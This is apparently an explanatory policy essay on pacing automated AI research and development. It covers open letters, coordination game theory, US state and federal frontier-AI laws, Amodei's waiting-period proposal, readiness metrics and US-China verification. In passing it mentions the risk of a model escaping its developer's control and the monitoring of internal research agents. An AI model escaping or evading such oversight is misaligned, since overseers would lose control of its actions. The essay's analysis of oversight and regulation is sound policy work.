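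In the hospital example, Alder can consistently believe that slowing down alone is useless and want a rule that makes every developer slow down, including Alder. Its six-month delay doesn't help defenders if its rivals are independent, but the same delay closes the exposure window if everyone slows down and defenders start at once.

*Pacing the Frontier*, which lab employees signed in July, takes a similar view. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI R&D, so that the world would have the option of buying time. It does not ask for an immediate pause.

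Published counts of the signatures differ because people kept signing. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, July 28, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison has since recorded 1,324. The signatories include Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, writing that AI research may one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace" it.

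Before the letter, *Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed a scheme in which developers pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Axios calls the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. Anthropic says it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. If that is true, its preferences don't fit the dilemma, because it would rather slow down with the others than race ahead alone.

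Suppose a developer values the outcome at 3 if everyone slows, 2 if it races while the others slow, 1 if everyone races, and 0 if it slows while any of the others race. It will slow if it is more than 50% sure that all the others will. By the earlier calculation for four rivals, it will race if it is 80% sure that each rival will slow, but it will slow if it is 95% sure of each. Greater trust in its rivals can therefore change its choice without any change in its values.

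In a true prisoner's dilemma, racing while the others slow might be worth 4. The developer would then race even if it were sure the others would slow down, and checking on rivals would achieve nothing without penalties for cheating. It is hard to know which example is closer to reality. Anthropic gives up little by making its statement while no such agreement exists, and it warns that developers would have an "enormous" incentive to cheat quietly.

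Anthropic sets demanding conditions for a useful slowdown. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also have to agree in advance what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. It notes that earlier arms control agreements took decades to build, and doubts that the world has that long.

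In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) thinks Anthropic still understates the difficulty. Its report never mentions China, which Goldstein considers perhaps the greatest obstacle because China is determined to catch up. An agreement without China's developers could still gain some time, since they are usually several months behind. But a long pause by American companies alone would use up that lead.

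OpenAI has moved towards a similar position. In June it proposed an international body that could slow AI development, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported. In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Considering people's capabilities takes some account of the world outside the company. But OpenAI would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is mostly a matter of developer readiness. According to Constantin, OpenAI doesn't specify where that limit should be or who would enforce it.

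IFP finds the word "pacing" too vague to guide policy and points out that the letter doesn't justify its claims in any detail. It proposes setting thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research are too risky. A developer that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. This approach has an advantage over a simple pause because some of the resources taken from research would go towards the preparations a pause is meant to allow.

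### A general halt, or resilience first?

Some people want to go much further than pacing. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Over 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. The signatories want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it.

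Many supporters of a halt doubt that developers will learn to align superintelligent systems before building them. If these supporters are right, no developer is well prepared, and faster AI research would only bring the danger closer. Their demand for public support would also give people outside the companies a veto, which none of the developers' safety frameworks do. But as with coordinated pacing, any developer that ignored a moratorium could take the lead, and a moratorium would have to hold for much longer.

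Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take nearly the opposite view. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, even when its abilities improve quickly. They expect this to leave more time to adapt than forecasts of sudden upheaval suggest. They favor making society resilient to many possible dangers, and they worry that trying to keep AI in a few hands would concentrate power and make everyone depend on a few companies not failing.

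OpenAI supports pacing but shares some of this outlook. Its *Built for broad benefit* describes the safer future as one where power is widely distributed, so that more people can help build a "resilience ecosystem". The Next Web notes that the companies whose employees signed the pacing letter had championed openness in a statement only days before, although Willison points out that Anthropic didn't sign it.

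Slow adoption is less reassuring about attackers than about the economy. A hospital may need a year to approve and install new software, but a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. If Alder released its hacking model to everyone at once, without filters, the diffusion lag would be zero and the exposure window would last as long as the repairs take. Hospitals would have to finish repairs in 3 months instead of 12 to keep the window at its original length.

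Resilience doesn't require unguarded releases, however, and every other approach depends on it. Alder could slow down for six months and give hospitals an early warning, but that wouldn't help if the hospitals had nobody to install the repairs. The disagreement is about what developers should do while institutions strengthen their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly let research continue. Supporters of pacing want to be able to slow research down in case the institutions can't keep up.

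## What do governments check now, and what would a rule covering the whole field need?

Slowing AI research when institutions can't keep up requires someone to notice the problem and have the power to act. Governments can already stop some releases, but they see much less of the research companies do beforehand, and none of the main laws makes a developer's next step depend on whether anyone outside the company is prepared.

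### What the current laws cover

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, and they normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. The framework must cover models used only inside the company, so the law reaches internal research.

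New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). IFP notes that the act's frameworks must also cover internal models. But neither law requires a company to disclose anything specific to automated R&D, and neither would have required OpenAI to disclose July's attack on Hugging Face. California's whistleblower protections may be more useful, since they could cover an employee who reasonably believes that automated research is creating a catastrophic danger.

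Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also starts in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If the auditors examine internal research as well as released models, the state will no longer have to trust a company's description of its own safeguards.

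The revenue thresholds matter most for the spread of capabilities. In the hospital example, California's main duties would apply to Alder but perhaps not to the smaller developer that published the copy. California also plans to publish yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report. These will cover several companies, but they will describe what has gone wrong at developers, not how quickly hospitals can repair their software. Some of this may change as officials work out the details. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to influence AI rules in other states and countries.

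The European Union's AI Act has no revenue exemption for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's duties unless they pose systemic risk. The law also applies to foreign companies that put a model on the EU market. The Act is weakest on internal use, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A model that a company used only for its own research could stay outside the rules.

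The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, comes closest to covering the whole field. Under the code, companies should consider capabilities such as the automation of AI research, and study other models on the market and forecasts of technical trends. But each company uses that information to assess its own model. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger power than California's fines.

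### Who can test a model, and who can stop it?

CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department. Its published tests of Chinese models are some of the best evidence on how fast capabilities spread. IFP wants it to have at least 184 staff, its own people stationed inside the leading companies, and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. IFP proposes funding of $84 million a year, which is less than the $100 million in free model use that Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners. IFP calls this funding a minimum and thinks that managing a real response to automated research would take much more.

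Britain's AISI says it receives £66 million a year in funding. It tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to stop a release. Like CAISI, it has published much more about how soon others can match a dangerous model than about how long outsiders would take to prepare for one.

The American government can stop a release by other means, as it did in June, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. It also reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

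The evidence behind such decisions is still thin. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening an existing executive order and calls for safety claims to rest on evidence that others can verify. Congress also has no obvious place to handle the subject, and the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends a special committee of both chambers for automated AI R&D.

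Even a good test before release comes late for this risk, because by then the company may have spent months using the model to speed up work on its successor.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants rules that apply earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on November 30 and outlines a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises what it would require of companies at or near the frontier:

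- They would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties would test their models, and could block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
- They would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
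- They could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The article describes the difference as a sign of the pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Anthropic may lengthen the period later. During the 14 days, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

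Suppose building the next model takes six months of work at the current pace, and the newest model doubles that pace once researchers can use it. If they can use it immediately, the next model takes three months. If they must wait 60 days, they do two months of work at the old pace and the remaining four months' worth at double speed, for a total of four months. A 90-day wait raises the total to four and a half months, but a 14-day wait adds only about a week to the original three months.

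The wait would slow today's pace only slightly, but it would have a much larger effect if research became extremely fast, the runaway case that Amodei is most worried about. With a model that made research ten times as fast, the next generation would take 18 days without a wait and about 72 days with a 60-day wait. A 60-day wait for each generation would also limit developers to about six generations a year, however fast the agents worked.

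If a 15% improvement doesn't count as "significantly more capable", a developer could double its models' capabilities in five such steps without triggering the rule. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that went through a full waiting period.

The plan mostly addresses developer readiness, since it would make every leading company meet standards for its own models. It could also help outsiders by slowing the arrival of new threats. If the law gave hospital suppliers access to the new model during the wait, they would have up to three months to use it before it could speed up its successor. In June, Anthropic had gone further towards helping outsiders prepare. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's policy framework had a second part on preparing society, alongside audits and power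 for the government to block risky models.

Anthropic has taken other steps on its own. It has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens already moved. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so outsiders can't count on them lasting.

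### Three bills in Congress

American lawmakers have three main proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. As recently as June, a bipartisan draft would have blocked such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

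| Bill | Who would test models | Power over releases | Power over the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release | CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Each advanced model needs approval | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | No direct limit |

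The SAFE draft is the only one that directly addresses research acceleration. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the inputs used to build a model, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The draft's tests would apply before a company used a model internally as well as before release.

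If CAISI capped growth at ninefold a year, the normal pace in Anthropic's example, a company improving twice as fast would use up its allowance in six months. It would then have to stop or find other work for its researchers and computers until the year ended.

Enforcing such a cap would be hard because estimates of Anthropic's speedup alone vary widely with the method. A limit on computing power is easier to check, but it would miss gains from better algorithms, the gains automated research is most likely to produce. CAISI could in principle set either limit according to how fast defenders can prepare. That would make the draft the most direct legal route to a threshold based on ecosystem readiness, though CAISI would need staff and data it doesn't yet have.

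The sponsors want the bill to set minimum standards that states can add to, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it had become law in early December, those measures would have begun in June 2028, three months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher.

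Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House to provide for federal oversight of AI development as well as deployment. It would give the government more information about internal research. According to IFP, the July version would have required developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

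A fourth bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make the speedup itself reportable. According to IFP, developers would have to tell the government when an internal model had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. If officials passed the warning on, defenders could get it before the faster research produced a new threat, though the bill wouldn't slow that research down.

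### The Institute for Progress's if-then plan

IFP proposes deciding in advance what to do if research accelerated dangerously, without imposing limits now. It wants CAISI to write guidelines with the leading developers, chipmakers and outside evaluators. The guidelines would define unacceptable risk, specify how much human oversight automated research needs, and suggest how to divide resources between building capabilities and controlling them. They would also include a plan to move researchers and computing power elsewhere if a company crossed a threshold, while keeping the company commercially viable.

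The resources would go to safety research, stronger defences and what IFP calls diffusion. Diffusion here means wider use of existing AI, such as a hospital checking its software with a model that has safeguards, not the spread of a dangerous model without them.

In the simple model used earlier, a company whose AI agents do the research makes discoveries half as fast if it halves the computing power it spends on new capabilities, so a company working at double the normal pace would return to the normal pace. It could use the freed computing power to search for flaws in hospital software. But Glasswing found flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them, so some of the money would have to pay for people to write, test and install the repairs.

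IFP tests its proposals against five criteria. A proposal should target serious and irreversible harms, interfere as little as possible with the use of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It should also avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

Because of these criteria, the plan is easier to support than an immediate limit on research, but it leaves the hardest choices for later. IFP doesn't ask the government or companies to commit to any particular guidelines. It only wants developers to voluntarily publish figures on their automated research, including how often people review the agents' work and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Defenders could use the second figure to estimate how much warning they have, but a company in a close race may prefer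 to keep that information private.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes the goal in terms closer to ecosystem readiness. Leicht argues that research should go faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when more acceleration would overwhelm institutions. But Leicht adds that there is no agreed way to do this, and expects policymakers to rush into a flawed version without one.

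### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that a leading company could use safety rules to hold back competitors.

The charge has some basis. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wanted to slow a race that Anthropic was winning. Karpf wants regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

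A month later, a draft bill that Anthropic had given to lawmakers became public. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government could not have blocked a model that only doubled the speed of AI research, even if several such dangers were likely to follow within a year. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft put business interests ahead of safety and might even have made dangerous releases harder to stop.

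OpenAI has faced similar criticism. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal described in detail how federal law would override state law but said much less about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess the companies.

Amodei's November plan partly answers the objection. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a modest model would have no new costs, and states could still pass stronger laws. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also asked in June for compulsory tests, including tests for automated R&D. That request was tougher than the October draft's grounds for blocking a model.

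Whether the waiting period would favour the leader depends on how lawmakers write it. Anthropic's own version applies to models that advance the frontier. If the law did the same, the leader would have to wait but a company three months behind would not, so the gap would shrink. If the law applied to every model above a fixed level, all the strongest developers would wait in turn and keep their order. This would protect the leader and make the charge of capture much stronger.

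The best reply to Karpf is to let a public body decide, as the SAFE draft would. Lawmakers can use a sensible rule that a company proposed for selfish reasons, if they set the thresholds and choose the testers themselves. The choice of testers is especially important because Anthropic's October draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Anthropic had proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators in its June framework, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one.

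### Four ways to build outside readiness into a rule

None of these proposals specifies how to test whether the world is ready. A rule could address this by giving developers a second test, requiring notice to defenders, holding every frontier developer to the same duties, or asking a regulator to make a finding.

Suppose that Alder, which has excellent security, develops a new hacking ability in month 0. A rival develops the same ability in month 6 and puts it behind filters. In month 9, a smaller developer publishes an open-weight copy. Hospital suppliers need 12 months to make repairs. If Alder warns the suppliers immediately, hospitals are exposed for three months. If attackers can get past the rival's filters, hospitals are exposed for six months.

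This table compares a weak version of each rule with a strong one, assuming that the rival's filters hold:

| Rule | Weak version | Exposure window | Strong version | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second test | Alder holds its model back and nobody else changes plans | 3 months | Alder helps suppliers finish in 9 months | None |
| Notice period | Alder gives notice when it releases the model in month 4 | 7 months | Alder gives notice three months before the model exists | None |
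| Duties for everyone | The law doesn't reach the open-weight developer | 3 months | The open-weight developer has to wait until month 12 | None |
| Regulator's finding | Suppliers wait two months for the finding, then start | 5 months | The finding takes two months but brings money that cuts repairs to 7 months | None |

A second test would require Alder to show that its own safeguards work and that defenders will be ready before the ability spreads. Alder meets the first requirement but misses the second by three months. Holding back the model wouldn't solve the problem if the other developers work independently. So the rule should also let Alder pass by helping suppliers, for example by sharing the model with them or paying engineers. Otherwise it would penalize the most careful company for a delay that it can't fix by waiting.

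A second test also gives the suppliers a kind of veto. If Alder can't proceed until they finish, some may see less reason to hurry, and a competitor of Alder's could even benefit from their delay. A time limit would reduce this problem, but some hospitals might still be unprepared when it ran out.

Requiring notice is less burdensome, and it's the only one of the four rules that can work without slowing anyone's research. Its value depends almost entirely on when the duty begins. If it begins at release, Alder could use the model privately for four months before telling anyone, which more than doubles the exposure window. Starting from a credible forecast would close that window, though the forecast will sometimes be wrong and suppliers may do unnecessary work. Rivals and attackers could also learn from a notice what is possible, which is a reason to give the details to governments and suppliers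 first.

Of the rules in the table, only duties for everyone would deal with the rival directly. If the rival's filters fail in month 6, the strong versions of the other three rules still leave hospitals exposed for three months. A common standard could require the rival to have better filters before it used or released the model. It is hard to decide who counts as a frontier developer. A law that covers only the leading companies would miss the company that publishes a copy nine months later, so the duties should depend on what a model can do, not on its developer's size or rank. A developer near the back of the field might reasonably complain that it must wait for an ability that others have had for months, but its release removes the last safeguards.

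A New York State Assembly (2026) statement calls on all frontier developers to negotiate, without waiting for a law, a joint pacing framework that third parties can verify. A voluntary agreement could start sooner than a statute, but any company could refuse to join. Competitors that agree to slow their work may also violate antitrust law unless the government exempts them.

A regulator can combine information that no single company has, such as confidential forecasts from several developers and repair records from hospitals. It can also pay for repairs or order them, which no developer can do. But it takes time to reach a finding, and its officials may face pressure from companies that want to release a model or from politicians who don't want to declare the country unprepared. Suppliers should therefore start work at the first warning, while the regulator decides whether anyone has to slow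 down.

The four rules can work together. Alder's forecast could start the notice period, and the regulator could compare that forecast with the repair records. Any delay the regulator ordered could apply to every developer whose model had reached the same ability, and Alder could shorten it by helping suppliers finish their repairs sooner. The second test would then be part of the regulator's decision instead of a separate burden on whichever company comes first.

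### What could a regulator measure?

A rule covering the whole field would need evidence about how long defenders take, how fast capabilities spread, how well rivals guard their models and whether governments can respond. All four can be measured, and people would have a reason to influence the results.

Repair times are the most direct measure, but an average that covers only finished repairs can look excellent even when many flaws remain unfixed. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported are still unpatched, so nobody can yet calculate a median repair time for all of them. A supplier could also improve its score by labelling difficult flaws as minor or by releasing patches that nobody installs. A better measure is the share of hospitals running the repaired software, checked by someone other than the supplier.

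The gap between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates the diffusion lag, but a company that wanted permission to proceed could choose the longest published estimate. Developers can also shift the estimate by tuning models to public tests or hiding their best models. Private tests of a particular danger, such as hacking, are harder to manipulate, but they also show only how large the gap was in the past.

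Testers can measure rivals' safeguards by counting how many dangerous requests a model refuses, but developers can train models to refuse the requests they expect in the test. Averaging scores across developers would also be misleading. If four developers had perfect filters and a fifth had none, the average would be 80%, but attackers would use the fifth model. The weakest filter matters most, along with how well each company monitors its internal research agents.

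State capacity is the hardest to measure, because budgets and staff numbers don't show whether an agency could act in time. A drill would be more informative. A government could send an unannounced test warning about a software flaw and count the days until hospitals had installed a harmless update. An independent auditor should choose the scenario and publish the results, because agencies that want more money may be tempted to do badly, and politicians who want to look competent may prefer an easy drill.

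The regulator should estimate a separate exposure window for each danger, with a range, rather than give the country a single readiness score. A country might repair software within weeks but need years to produce a vaccine, and an average of the two would be little use for judging either danger. If hospital repairs take 9 to 15 months and the ability spreads after 6 to 9, hospitals could be exposed for anywhere from zero to nine months. Lawmakers would then have to specify how much of that uncertainty is acceptable. Regulators will often act too late if they must first prove that a window is likely, but almost no research on powerful models could continue if developers had to prove that no window is possible.

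### Foreign developers, verification and the talks with China

An American law can't stop a company in China from publishing model weights. The United States could punish companies that host or sell such a model at home, but anyone could still download it from servers abroad. The open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 came from Moonshot, a Chinese company, so this is the most likely way for a domestic version of any of the four rules to fail.

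A domestic rule could still slow foreign developers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much those companies rely on American work, which nobody knows well.

If American delays didn't slow Chinese developers at all, waiting would use up the American lead. In the earlier calculation, a 90-day wait added a month and a half to each generation, so four waits would use up a six-month lead. If each wait also delayed Chinese developers by half as much, it would take eight. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and wants to keep export controls on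 chips to protect the lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this leaves too little time, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume research as slowly as the race allowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. If Amodei is right that careful companies can make the risk very small, a domestic rule might be enough to address the danger of companies losing control of their models. It would still not be enough for hospitals, which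 also have to deal with models from developers the rule doesn't cover.

An international agreement would need ways to detect cheating. IFP thinks the American government could enforce a domestic rule with existing tools, because it can take companies to court. Rival governments can't do that to each other. Large data centres are hard to hide, but it's difficult to tell from outside whether one is serving customers or running thousands of research agents. A limit only on training runs might miss much of the research, since the agents that write code and analyse results use models that are already trained.

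IFP wants CAISI and the industry to form a consortium that would develop verification tools, test them on real hardware and plan a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would also look for ways to monitor a foreign country's computing without that country's help. These tools don't yet exist in a form that either government would rely on, and an agreement to slow down would be hard to trust without them. IFP therefore wants this work to start before anyone has decided whether to slow research.

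In September, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay under human control. IFP suggests using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification methods.

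The incident channel could be useful sooner. If Alder's model escaped, or if a Chinese developer was about to publish the weights of a model with a new hacking ability, a quick warning would give hospitals in both countries more time to prepare. Neither government would have to slow its research or let inspectors into its data centres. But each would have to believe that the other would use the warning to repair its own systems before using it to attack.
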